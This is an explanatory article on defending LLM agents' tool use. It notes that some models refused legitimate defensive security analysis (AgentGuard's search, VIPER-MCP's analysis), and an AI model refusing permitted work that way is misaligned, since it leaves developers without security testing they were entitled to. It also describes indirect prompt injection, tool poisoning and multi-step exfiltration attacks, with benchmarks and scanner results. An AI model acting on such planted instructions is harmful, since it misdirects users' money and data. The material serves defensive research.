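# Defences for secure tool use by LLM agents

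## What happens when an agent calls a tool, and where can it go wrong?

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop that lets it call tools and read their results. A tool is a software function with a name, a description and a list of arguments. It might read a file, send an email or move money between accounts. Agents now browse websites, edit files, run code and keep notes from one session to the next.

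Tool use creates a security problem because the user gives the agent authority to act. A person can still ignore a bad answer from a tricked chatbot, but a tricked agent may spend the user's money before anyone checks. In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, a survey of 247 papers, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat agent security as a problem of software systems and not just of model behaviour. They ask whether untrusted content can redirect the agent's actions or misuse its permissions. Defences for secure tool use are the methods developers put inside or around an agent to prevent this.

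### The agent loop and the bill

A tool call is a structured request by the agent to run a named function with given arguments. The model does not run the function. It writes out the request, and ordinary code around the model, the runtime, executes it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The language model inside the agent that decides which tools to call, and in what order, is the orchestrator. (Usage varies: Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, give that name to the surrounding code.)

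*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool use as a loop. The agent A receives the user's request q and produces its first tool calls, t₀ = A(q). The runtime executes them in the environment, meaning the files, accounts and mailboxes that the tools can access, and returns a result o₀. Each result leads to the next calls, tᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁), until the agent stops calling tools or reaches a limit on rounds. The agent remembers earlier rounds, so the original request still affects its calls, but from the second round on, its newest input comes from the environment rather than the user.

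Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment for agents, include a task in which a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a text file. With some invented details, it runs like this:

1. Request. The user asks the assistant to pay the December electricity bill, which is in a file. The runtime passes this to the model together with descriptions of the available tools: read a file, list past transactions, send a payment, send an email.
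2. Choice of tool. The model cannot pay yet, because it has neither a recipient nor an amount. It picks the file-reading tool.
3. Arguments. It fills in the name of the file.
4. Execution. The runtime opens the file.
5. Result. The text of the bill goes back to the model: the electricity company's account number, an amount of €84.20 and a due date.

In the second round, the model picks the payment tool and copies the account number and amount from the bill into the tool's arguments, and the runtime sends the money. In the third round, the model makes no more tool calls and tells the user that the bill is paid. This is a workflow, a sequence of tool calls that together carry out a task.

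Now suppose the file came from outside, and an attacker who could write to it has added text meant to make the agent put a different account number into the payment. If the attack works, the €84.20 goes to the attacker, and the assistant still reports that it has paid the bill. Only the file's content was malicious; the user's request was reasonable and the payment tool worked as designed.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent's actions by planting instructions in content it reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's own prompt. The indirect attack is possible because the model receives the request and the bill as one stream of text, and language models, as Debenedetti and colleagues put it, have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

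The bill is difficult for any defence to handle because the user never named the recipient. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside content, and classes this one as "param-open": the user fixes the action, but the agent has to read the recipient and the amount from the file. A request to change an address to one that the user types out leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on a to-do list leaves the action itself open. The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the bill's contents, since it needs them to make the payment. A forged bill with the wrong account number is a related fraud that involves no injection, and it would fool many people too.

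### Tools from strangers

The bank in this example could have written every tool itself, but developers also connect agents to tools written by others, often through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A provider runs an MCP server that offers the agent data, prompt templates and functions to execute. The MCP specification includes a warning that these capabilities come through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". The version of 28 July 2026 tightened authorisation, according to the MCP blog, but authorisation governs who may connect to what, so an authorised tool can still be deceptive.

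Tool poisoning is malicious content placed in a tool's own description or code. A poisoned description can influence the agent because the model reads it. In AgentDojo, for instance, the agent's prompt includes the documentation of every available tool alongside the user's request. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, assume an attacker who can add tools to an agent's toolkit through a third-party platform. A poisoned payment tool could send money to the wrong account even if the electricity bill the agent was paying contained nothing malicious.

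### Five points of attack

An attacker can target the agent's choice of tool, so that it calls a function the user never asked for. In the bill example, the agent could make a second transfer in addition to the legitimate one. Or the agent may have two payment tools, the bank's and a stranger's, and the description of the stranger's tool steers the model towards it.

The redirected €84.20 payment is an attack on the arguments. The agent calls the right tools in the right order, but one value is wrong, so a log of tool names would look normal. Ji and colleagues list loose control over tool selection and loose control over tool parameters as separate causes of failure in the defences they examined. The distinction matters in practice because removing every tool the task does not need still leaves the payment tool, which the task requires. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's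 test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

Both of these attacks usually arrive through returned text, but that text can also do damage without any further tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing containing text that makes the agent recommend the hotel regardless of its merits. In the bill example, planted text could lead the assistant to report the bill as already paid. The electricity company would get nothing, and there would be no suspicious call to block. Injected text can also prevent the agent from completing its task. Most models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 lost 10 to 25 percentage points of task completion under attack.

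A tool call can also expose data without any injection, because whoever runs the tool receives everything the agent puts in the call's arguments. If the assistant sends the bill to an outside service that extracts amounts from documents, that service also receives the customer's name, address and account number. It doesn't need this data to extract the amount, but it receives it even when the agent does what the user wanted.

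Finally, calls that are harmless on their own can do harm in combination. A banking assistant may routinely list past transactions and send emails, but listing the transactions and then emailing them to a stranger leaks data. A check that looks at each call separately could stop this only by blocking one of two ordinary actions. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) built about half of its attacks this way and measured the two steps separately. An agent based on GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of the valid runs, and once it had the data, it sent them to the attacker 97.7% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

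### Integrity, confidentiality and the two metrics

These attacks can breach integrity, where the agent takes an unauthorised action, or confidentiality, where it makes an unauthorised disclosure. The redirected payment breaches integrity, and the emailed transaction list breaches confidentiality (and integrity as well, if nobody asked for an email). Zhan and colleagues divide their attacks in much the same way, with 30 that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data. A defence can protect one without protecting the other. For example, a rule that allows payments only to known recipients would prevent the €84.20 loss but would not affect what the document service learns about the customer. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the data at risk also include whatever the agent comes across during its task.

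Researchers mostly report two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Suppose a bank gives its assistant 50 ordinary tasks and it completes 40, so utility is 80%. The bank then runs 200 sessions containing text planted by an attacker, and the agent does what the attacker wanted in 30 of them, so attack success is 15%. Next, the bank adds a filter that blocks every payment. Attack success drops to 2%, but the assistant can no longer pay bills and completes only 20 of the 50 tasks. Utility has halved to 40%, which the attack success rate alone would not show.

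Utility alone can mislead in the opposite direction, since an agent that readily follows its user's instructions may also follow an attacker's. The 2024 AgentDojo results show both problems. Cohere's Command R+ had an attack success rate of just 0.95%, but it completed only about 25% of its tasks with no attacker present. It was often too weak to carry out anyone's instructions. GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks with no attacker present, but carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when attacked. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. That pattern has not held up as a general rule. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026, it succeeded 0.3% of the time with no added defence. Because they used one well-known attack, this result doesn't show that the model resists attacks in general.

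Utility and attack success rate are better reported separately than combined into one score. Zhang and colleagues multiply utility by the share of attacks that fail, so an agent with 100% utility and 56.44% attack success scores 43.56%. Under this formula, an agent that completes half its tasks and never yields to an attack scores 50%, and so does one that completes every task but yields to half the attacks, though a bank would not consider them equally good. It is also better to report a third number, utility under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues define as the share of attacked sessions in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

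Even a low attack success rate doesn't show how much harm the successful attacks do, because a sent spam link counts the same as an emptied account. The rate also describes single attempts, while a real attacker can plant text in many files. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%.

### The three common benchmarks

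Most published figures come from three test collections, which Ji and colleagues identify as the main ones for indirect prompt injection against agents.

| | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 97 user tasks, 629 security cases | 17 user cases × 62 attacker cases = 1,054 | 10 scenarios with one agent each, 50 tasks, 400 attack tools |
| What the agent does | Works through the whole task in a simulated environment | Continues from a prepared tool result | Plans and carries out a task with simulated tools |
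| Where the attacker gets in | Content that tools return | Content that tools return | User prompt, tool results, memory, system prompt, added tools |
| What counts as a successful attack | The environment ends up in the state the attacker wanted | The agent calls the harmful tool, or fetches private data and sends them on | The agent uses the attacker's tools |

AgentDojo comes closest to the loop described above. It has four environments (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking) and pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. Banking, with 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, supplies 144 of the 629 cases. Ordinary code then inspects the accounts and mailboxes to check the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. One travel attack succeeds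 only if the agent both books an expensive hotel and emails out the user's personal data. It succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, often because the agent did only one of the two, so an attack can be scored as a failure even if the agent leaked the user's data.

The collection has also grown, so two papers that both report "AgentDojo" results may not have run the same test. The *AgentDojo* page from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists 14 attacker goals for the office environment, up from 6 in the original. That change alone raises the total number of combinations from 629 to 949, which fits the "over 900" in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). A US government version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixed bugs, dropped some low-quality tasks and added attacks that steal data in bulk.

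InjecAgent is cheaper to run but more artificial. Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has already made the right first call, give it a tool result containing the attacker's text, and observe what it does next, so the benchmark does not measure whether the agent would have finished the user's task. Their headline attack success rate also excludes runs with unusable output. If 100 runs produce 60 usable outputs and 15 successful attacks, the reported rate is 25%, compared with 15% if all runs are counted.

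Agent Security Bench has the broadest coverage, and its results depend heavily on where the attack enters. Across 13 models, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 72.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.6% for attacks through tool results and 7.9% for attacks through the agent's stored memory. An average across all of these is a poor estimate of the risk in the bill example, where the attacker controls only a file.

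All three collections date from 2024, and researchers usually run them as static tests, with a fixed set of attacks written before the defence was built. Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo to be extended with new attacks, and two successors build on that idea. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) describes as an open-ended benchmark for more realistic settings, has longer workflows and includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent that ignores every instruction in what it reads will fail. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, is an adaptive test that runs on top of both AgentDojo and AgentDyn and rewrites its attacks in response to the defence being tested.

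## Have defences lagged behind attacks, and why?

Two surveys from March and April 2025 concluded that researchers had worked more on attacking agents' tool use than on defending it. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) called research on defences against tool attacks "notably scarce". *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 900 papers, described defences for secure tool calls as "less studied" than attacks.

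Both surveys list more than three times as many attacks as defences, though neither puts a number on the gap itself. Yu and colleagues list ten attacks and two defences. The defences are GuardAgent, in which a second agent checks the first one's actions by running code, and AgentGuard, which looks for unsafe workflows before deployment. Wang and colleagues also list ten attacks, and add a third defence, PrivacyAsst, which uses encryption to keep user data private from tools. Their ten attacks exclude two papers they mention in which agents are used to break into websites. Three of the attacks Yu and colleagues list are of a similar kind, and excluding them leaves seven attacks and two defences.

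However, the two surveys are not independent. Nine of the March survey's twelve authors also worked on the April one, and eight of the ten attacks appear in both lists, as do GuardAgent and AgentGuard. It is safer to treat the surveys as one judgement than as two teams reaching the same conclusion.

It is also unclear whether a lag would mean that researchers have published fewer defences than attacks, published them later, or published defences that don't protect agents well enough. Both surveys describe only how much research exists, but a reader could easily take "less studied" to mean all three.

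### Fewer papers

The number of defences depends heavily on how a surveyor classifies each one. Anything that stops planted text from redirecting the electricity bill payment makes tool use safer, but a surveyor can just as reasonably call it a defence against prompt injection. Yu and colleagues classify StruQ this way, and list it under the agent's "brain", meaning its language model, rather than under tools. StruQ is a 2024 method that puts the model's input into a structured format and trains the model to respect it. Wang and colleagues place StruQ in a chapter on deployed language models in general, along with Spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources. That chapter cites at least seven defence works that explicitly address prompt injection. Moving seven of these to the tools section would raise its total from three defences to ten, the same as the number of attacks.

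But the attacks would have to be reclassified too. The same chapter describes 19 works on prompt injection attacks, and adding those gives 29 attacks against ten defences, which is almost the ratio we started with. The way the surveys classify papers explains why they found only two or three defences for tools, but not why attacks outnumbered defences.

The survey by Yu and colleagues also omits IsolateGPT and f-secure, two designs from 2024 that isolate parts of an agent from one another. Neither appears in its reference list. Including them would double the survey's count of defences from two to four, although ten attacks against four defences would still be a clear imbalance.

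By 2026 the imbalance had gone, at least for agent security as a whole. Ling and colleagues searched six databases and search engines for papers published between January 2023 and 27 April 2026, and labelled each of the 247 they kept by its main purpose. They found 66 attack papers and 64 defence papers. (The rest are mostly benchmarks, surveys and evaluations.)

| What the count covers | Attacks | Defences |
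|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, tools section, March 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, tools section, April 2025 | 10 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, tools section plus prompt injection | 29 | at least 10 |
| Ling and colleagues, all agent security, April 2026 | 66 | 64 |

The field's growth probably accounts for much of the change. Only 45 of the 247 papers date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026. Most of the work had therefore not yet appeared when the surveys of early 2025 were written. If defence papers made up a larger share of the later work, the gap would have closed without anyone having miscounted. This is a guess, though, because Ling and colleagues don't break down attacks and defences by year.

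Different inclusion rules may also explain part of the change. Ling and colleagues excluded prompt injection papers that do not involve an agent, which would remove some of the 29 attacks in the table and some of the defences too. They also gave each paper a single main label, so a benchmark that introduces a new attack counts only as a benchmark. Under these rules, a difference of two papers between attacks and defences means little, but a ratio of three to one would probably still be visible.

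Defences against tool poisoning may still be scarce, even though the survey's overall totals for attacks and defences look balanced. Of the 247 papers, 156 deal with the security of tool use, but the survey does not divide that group into attacks and defences. Far more of the papers consider prompt injection (142) than malicious tools (34).

### Later papers

Among the works in the April survey, the earliest of the ten attacks appeared in October 2023 and made a model misuse its tools. GuardAgent followed eight months later, in June 2024. PrivacyAsst also came out in 2024, in a journal, and journals often publish papers well after they are finished. AgentGuard dates from February 2025.

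The first attack came shortly before the first defence, and six of the ten attacks are more recent than GuardAgent. The gap is even shorter for indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in a 2023 paper, and Yi and colleagues published a benchmark with defences the same year. Ling and colleagues likewise infer from their near-equal totals that defence research developed alongside attack research rather than as a delayed response to it. Their conclusion is plausible, but totals for the whole period are weak support for it because they don't show which papers came first.

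Defenders seem to have responded more slowly to malicious tools. In April 2024, Zhao and colleagues showed that tampering with the output of third-party services could make a system behave wrongly. In December 2024, ToolCommander used malicious tools to steal users' queries. Yet in March 2025, Yu and colleagues still described checking tools before connecting them, or testing them in an isolated environment, as ideas for future research. They had overlooked IsolateGPT, which partly does this, but a gap of almost a year for this threat is more serious than the eight months for tool attacks in general.

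Some delay is normal, because researchers can't design a specific countermeasure to an attack that nobody has described. They can still build general protections in advance, such as limits on what an agent may do.

### Weaker protection

Counting papers cannot show whether defences have lagged behind attacks, because defences could match attacks in number and still fail to stop them. Ling and colleagues warn against using their own figures that way, and they treat the attention a topic receives as separate from the strength of the evidence about it. They also point out that 48 of the 64 defence papers are preprints, as are 47 of the 66 attack papers. The evidence is therefore about equally provisional on both sides.

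In their assessment, researchers have produced many useful defence components without a good account of how to combine them. Suppose the bank installs a filter that looks for planted instructions, a rule limiting who can receive payments, and encryption for documents it sends to outside services. Even if each had good published results, the bank wouldn't know from them how much protection it gets from all three together, or whether they interfere with each other. For example, a filter can't search a document it receives in encrypted form.

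Attack success rates are better evidence if they come from adaptive tests. A static test may include only attacks that the defence's designers already knew about, so it can make the defence look stronger than it is.

Paper counts also miss protection that developers build into the models themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, resisted AgentDojo's standard attack almost every time without any added defence, but surveys of defence papers don't count whatever produced that resistance. Paper counts also miss private attack methods, so it isn't clear whether they understate defences or attacks more.

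Of the three kinds of lag, weaker protection matters most to someone deploying an agent, but the surveys contain the least evidence about it. Having 64 defence papers doesn't help a bank if none of the defences would have prevented the loss of the €84.20.

### Instructions, data and the comparison with SQL

One proposed cause is that natural language has no grammar separating instructions from data. Databases have a similar problem, but theirs has a reliable solution.

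Applications send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website lets customers search their past payments by recipient name. A careless developer might paste the customer's text straight into the SQL command. The database then receives a single string and may run part of what the customer typed as a command. This is called SQL injection, and an attacker can use it to read or delete other people's records.

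Parameterised queries prevent this:

1. The developer writes the command in advance, with a placeholder where the recipient's name will go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command while the placeholder is still empty.
3. The application supplies the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with the recipients in its records. It never treats the name as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

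Ordinary code provides the protection by applying the same rules every time, so the database does not need to detect suspicious names.

A language model has no equivalent of the second step, since the request and the bill reach it as one stream of text. Ling and colleagues add that the agent's intermediate plans are also text, so the boundary between data and control is easy to lose. Developers can label the bill as data and train the model to treat it that way, as with StruQ. The model may learn to do this very reliably, but training doesn't provide the guarantee that a parser does.

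The comparison also fails because an agent often has to read one result before it can choose its next call, whereas the bank's developer knows what the search command should do before any customer types a name. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not detect a forged account number, because an account number is data. A parameterised query would not detect a false name either. And with a to-do list, the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

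There is good evidence that this ambiguity makes agents vulnerable, since the AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o did not need any flaw in its tools. It is less clear that the ambiguity explains a lag in defences. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better while reading the same kind of undivided text, so progress is possible without a grammar. But the lack of one makes it hard to prove that a defence will hold against the next attack. That would help to explain weaker protection, but it gives researchers no obvious reason to write fewer defence papers and, if anything, encourages them to write more.

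### One way in, many to defend

Another common argument is that a defender has to cover every way into an agent, while an attacker needs only one. The premise that there are many ways in is well supported. The ten attacks in the April survey reach agents through prompts, images, added tools, altered tool results and tampering during training. In the larger collection of Ling and colleagues, eight threat surfaces, including web pages, files, stored memory and messages between agents, each appear in at least 25 papers.

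The same asymmetry affects research. A team can publish an attack by showing that it works on a few agents, but a team proposing a defence has to show that it stops a range of attacks, including ones the team did not invent, and that the agent can still do its job. This extra work probably reduces the number of defences published, but neither of the 2025 surveys measures the effect.

The defender's disadvantage can also be overstated, because a defender who controls the actions that matter doesn't have to recognise every possible attack. An attacker who wants the €84.20 can plant text in a bill, an email or a web page, but the money leaves only when the runtime executes a payment, so a check at that point covers every route to it. Ling and colleagues found that 209 of their 247 papers involve the stage at which the agent executes a tool call, and observe that much of the harm occurs only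 then. However, a check on payments would not catch an assistant that falsely reports a bill as paid.

Defenders face this asymmetry in most areas of computer security, including websites and company networks, so it cannot by itself explain why defences for tool use in particular were scarce in early 2025.

### Unvetted tools and long chains

Yu and colleagues suggest that third-party tools are part of the problem, and claim that no mechanism exists to stop a malicious provider from offering a harmful tool with a harmless description. The attacks in ToolCommander and by Zhao and colleagues show that such tools can do damage, but not how often anyone checks tools before connecting them, and the survey gives no figures on this. The claim that vetting is rare is plausible, but testing it would require a study of what platforms and developers do.

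Better vetting might not change the number of defence papers much either. A platform that employs people to review tools, or removes dishonest providers, improves security without publishing anything. A survey of research papers would not distinguish it from a platform that does nothing.

Long workflows create a different difficulty because nobody can test every possible workflow for harmful combinations of calls. The bank assistant's four tools allow 4 possible workflows with one call, 16 with two and 64 with three. An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible workflows of three calls and 3.2 million of five, without counting the different arguments each call could take.

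These numbers overstate the task, because most of the sequences are pointless and a single rule can cover many of the rest. If the bank forbids sending transaction data to unknown addresses, and can reliably track where that data goes, the number of other calls in between does not matter. Yu and colleagues call for research to move from single tool calls to chains of them, but do not measure how well defences work as chains grow. The InjecAgent results show that two-step attacks work, but not that longer ones are harder to stop. Ling and colleagues conclude that benchmarks still give too little coverage to risks that develop over many steps, so the data to test this explanation may not exist yet.

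### The cost of protection

The last proposed cause is that protection makes agents less useful. For instance, a rule that allows payments only to known recipients would stop a customer from paying the first bill from a new electricity company.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block many more legitimate tasks than attacks. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a filter catches every attack but also blocks 2% of legitimate tasks. In 10,000 sessions, the filter stops one attack and disrupts about 200 honest customers. A bank may accept this if the attack would have emptied an account. It probably won't if the attack would have sent a spam link, and a developer who has to choose one setting for both kinds of attack may well turn the filter off.

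Researchers can directly measure how much a defence reduces an agent's utility, unlike the state of tool vetting. Ling and colleagues record the losses in utility, speed and flexibility that defence papers report. The size of the loss varies with the design, so it is evidence about particular defences more than about defence in general. Whether these losses have held defences back depends on how developers respond to them. Neither of the 2025 surveys has data on how many developers tried a defence and removed it because their agent stopped doing its job.

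## Can unsafe workflows be found before an agent is deployed?

Developers could keep more of an agent's usefulness if they knew in advance which workflows were dangerous and blocked only those. There are far too many workflows to check by hand, so Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, propose having the agent's own orchestrator search for the unsafe ones. They built AgentGuard, which they describe as a prototype, during a 2024 hackathon hosted by UC Berkeley.

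### Asking the orchestrator

Chen and Cong argue that finding unsafe workflows requires understanding the tools, proposing workflows the agent might produce, and running them. The orchestrator can already do this because its developer has given it the tool descriptions and permission to call the tools, and it plans workflows in normal use. An outside tester would need the same information and access, and might still propose workflows that this agent would never produce.

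The design depends on four assumptions:

- The agent runs in a controlled environment during the test, so a harmful workflow does no real damage.
- The test takes place before the developer adds moderation, so the orchestrator does not refuse to take part.
- Nobody has compromised the orchestrator, and it reports unsafe workflows instead of hiding them.
- The underlying model knows enough about security to recognise them.

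AgentGuard assumes that the orchestrator is uncompromised, which is a strong assumption when some tools come from unknown developers. The orchestrator reads the tool descriptions during the test, so a poisoned description could distort the search meant to find it. AgentGuard is therefore better suited to finding dangerous combinations of benign tools than to finding malicious tools.

AgentGuard works in four phases. Applied to the banking assistant, they might go like this:

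1. Identify. A separate prompting agent asks the orchestrator to review its tools and describe workflows that would violate basic security principles, especially workflows that combine several tools. The orchestrator reports that listing past transactions and then sending an email could leak a customer's data.
2. Validate by execution. The orchestrator writes a test case, which consists of specific tool calls and a way to detect the harmful outcome, and runs it. Here it lists the transactions of a dummy account, emails them to an outside test address and checks whether the message arrived.
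3. Generate constraints. A constraint agent works out which tool calls caused the harm and writes a rule to prevent it, such as a ban on emailing addresses outside the customer's contacts.
4. Validate the constraints. The constraint agent applies the rule and has the orchestrator run the same test again. If the message no longer arrives, the rule goes into a report for the developer.

Running the suspected workflows filters out dangers that the model hallucinated. The rules also have an advantage over a warning in the agent's prompt, because the operating system or other ordinary code can enforce them at run time even if an attacker controls the agent.

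However, the last phase checks only whether the rule stops the harmful outcome. A rule that blocked all email would pass, although it would also stop the assistant from sending a customer a receipt. To measure this loss of utility, AgentGuard would also need to rerun a set of legitimate tasks. Repeating one test shows little about other routes to the same harm, since the assistant might send the transaction data through a different tool.

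### The test on a coding agent

Chen and Cong tested AgentGuard on one agent, version 0.68.0 of the coding assistant Aider, with GPT-4o as its model. The constraints were rules for SELinux, a part of the Linux operating system that uses labels on files and programs to control which programs may access which files. In the prototype, GPT-4o also wrote these rules, because the team had no time to build a separate constraint agent.

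The orchestrator refused to look for unsafe workflows until Chen and Cong changed their prompt. It then proposed workflows that used tools it didn't have, such as a program for logging in to other computers. Telling it not to invent tools made no noticeable difference, but asking it to list its real tools first helped. Validation by execution went better, and most of the test cases ran without errors, though they were short Python programs, which GPT-4o is good at writing.

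Most of the problems were with the SELinux rules. GPT-4o wrote rules that referred to file labels nobody had created, for example a label for "sensitive" files. When Chen and Cong asked it to create the labels too, it got the commands wrong. They report that "only a very few" of the many rules could be applied and validated, and give no success rate for any phase. They also don't report how many unsafe workflows the orchestrator found, or how many it missed that a human expert would have found. The test shows that the whole process can work at least occasionally, but it doesn't show that AgentGuard made Aider safer.

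Chen and Cong blame the model, not their design, for the failed rules. That is plausible, and a newer model may well write better SELinux rules, but it may also be less willing to do the search. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a system that looks for exploitable flaws in MCP servers. The system confirmed flaws in up to 88 of 130 flawed servers when GPT-5.4-mini did the analysis, but in almost none with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to help. A developer can test an agent before adding moderation, but can't remove refusals that the model's maker has trained into it.

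### Emulating the tools

Running real tools is slow, and some are too dangerous to run even in a test. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model make up the tool results instead. When the agent asks to send a payment, GPT-4 writes a plausible reply from the bank, and no money moves. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases. It also reports that ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real test environment.

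ToolEmu mainly tests for accidents. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's instructions in ToolEmu's tests are harmless but leave out something important, and that an adversarial version of the emulator sets up situations in which the agent is likely to go wrong. A bank might use it to test what its assistant does when a customer asks it to pay "the electricity bill" and the folder holds two bills, one of them already paid.

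Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic. The other 31.2% were false alarms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* calls this share a false positive rate, but a false positive rate is how often ToolEmu flags a safe agent, which these figures don't measure.

Chen and Cong object that a language model wrote ToolEmu's tool specifications, so some of the tools do not exist. They also object that a general model plans the workflows instead of the orchestrator of the agent to be deployed, and that people vote on whether a failure counts instead of testing it by real execution. These criticisms are fair, but ToolEmu has a measured error rate, which AgentGuard lacks.

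Emulation is probably least reliable for long workflows. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models predict a program's results less accurately as more changes depend on one another. An emulated bank might return the wrong balance after several payments, and the agent would then react to an account that could not exist. Researchers still use emulation. *SafeAgent* (2025), for instance, has one simulator for ordinary tool results and another for risky ones.

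### Why a clean result doesn't prove safety

Neither AgentGuard nor ToolEmu can show that it has found every unsafe workflow. If the bank runs 300 randomly chosen workflows and none does any harm, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all workflows are harmful. But for an agent with 20 tools, 1% of the 3.2 million possible five-call workflows is 32,000, and an attacker needs only one. AgentGuard doesn't support even this limited conclusion, because the orchestrator generates its workflows, so they aren't a random sample. The model may also overlook the same danger in testing and in use.

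Some attacks, such as the redirected €84.20 payment, use an ordinary workflow. A rule against reading a file and then sending a payment would stop the assistant from paying any bill it reads in a file. Searching for unsafe workflows makes more sense for cases like the emailed transaction list, where the combination of steps is suspicious.

### Scanning tools before connecting them

A developer can also vet each tool before the agent connects to it. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) introduces McpSafetyScanner, which does this with three agents. One looks for ways to misuse an MCP server's functions, a second searches the web and research papers for related weaknesses and remedies, and a third writes a report. A scan takes less than a minute on a laptop. Radosevich and Halloran call the scanner accurate, but their evidence is that it found weaknesses they had already demonstrated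 on their own example servers.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and tested two other scanners on them. MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs, caught 4 of the 120. It mostly examines tool descriptions and data flow between tools, and the four servers it caught all had poisoned descriptions. It also has to launch a server to scan it, so any harmful start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect the code and configuration, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes.

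Zhao and colleagues built the 120 servers from a small set of parts, so the servers are less varied than their number suggests. Because the test included no harmless servers, it can't measure how often either scanner raises a false alarm.

Sun and colleagues tested McpSafetyScanner on 130 servers with known code flaws and 130 in which two experts had found none, converting its report into a yes-or-no verdict. It flagged 47 of the flawed servers and 56 of the others. They also tested Cisco's MCP Scanner, which, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), combines fixed rules, a language model's judgement and Cisco's own heuristics. It flagged 35 of the flawed servers and 32 of the others. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a similar failure when the Cisco scanner used only its offline rules on servers that someone had tampered with.

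| Scanner | Test | Problem in the servers | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scan | Zhao and colleagues | Deliberate malice | 3% | No data |
| McpSafetyScanner | Sun and colleagues | Code flaws | 36% | 43% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4 as judge | Sun and colleagues | Code flaws | 27% | 25% |
| Cisco, offline rules only | *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Tampering | 15.9% | 16.3% |

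A scanner that flags good and bad servers at about the same rate is almost useless to a developer. The Cisco scanner seems to do this mainly because it relies on a tool's description, while the flaw or tampering is often in the code. It also tends to flag powerful but harmless tools.

Scanners that analyse the code do better, at least on accidental flaws. Sun and colleagues' system, VIPER-MCP, follows a tool's arguments through the code to dangerous operations and then tries to trigger the flaw. It caught 120 of the 130 flawed servers with no false alarms, and takes about 15 minutes per server. But 67 of those servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it caught all of these again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, checked 41 alarms from their own code scanner,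 MCPInspect, and found that 37 were correct. They don't report how many flawed servers it missed.

Neither result is much evidence about providers who set out to deceive. Running a tool in isolation and watching what it does could help catch them, but *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) managed to run only part of a collection of real MCP projects. Many tools also need particular arguments or login details before they do anything risky.

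Researchers have found similar problems with scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), three scanners caught between 0% and 25.3% of malicious skills from sources kept apart for testing, and the one that caught the most also flagged about half of the harmless skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that 81.9% of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one. Several scanners used together would catch more, but *After the Party* (2026) estimates that 24% of the cases that none of its three scanners flagged should have been flagged.

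### Registries

A verified registry would check each tool once so that every developer would not have to. "Verified" can mean that the operator has confirmed who publishes a tool or that someone has inspected what it does. Only an inspection would reveal that a known publisher's tool is harmful.

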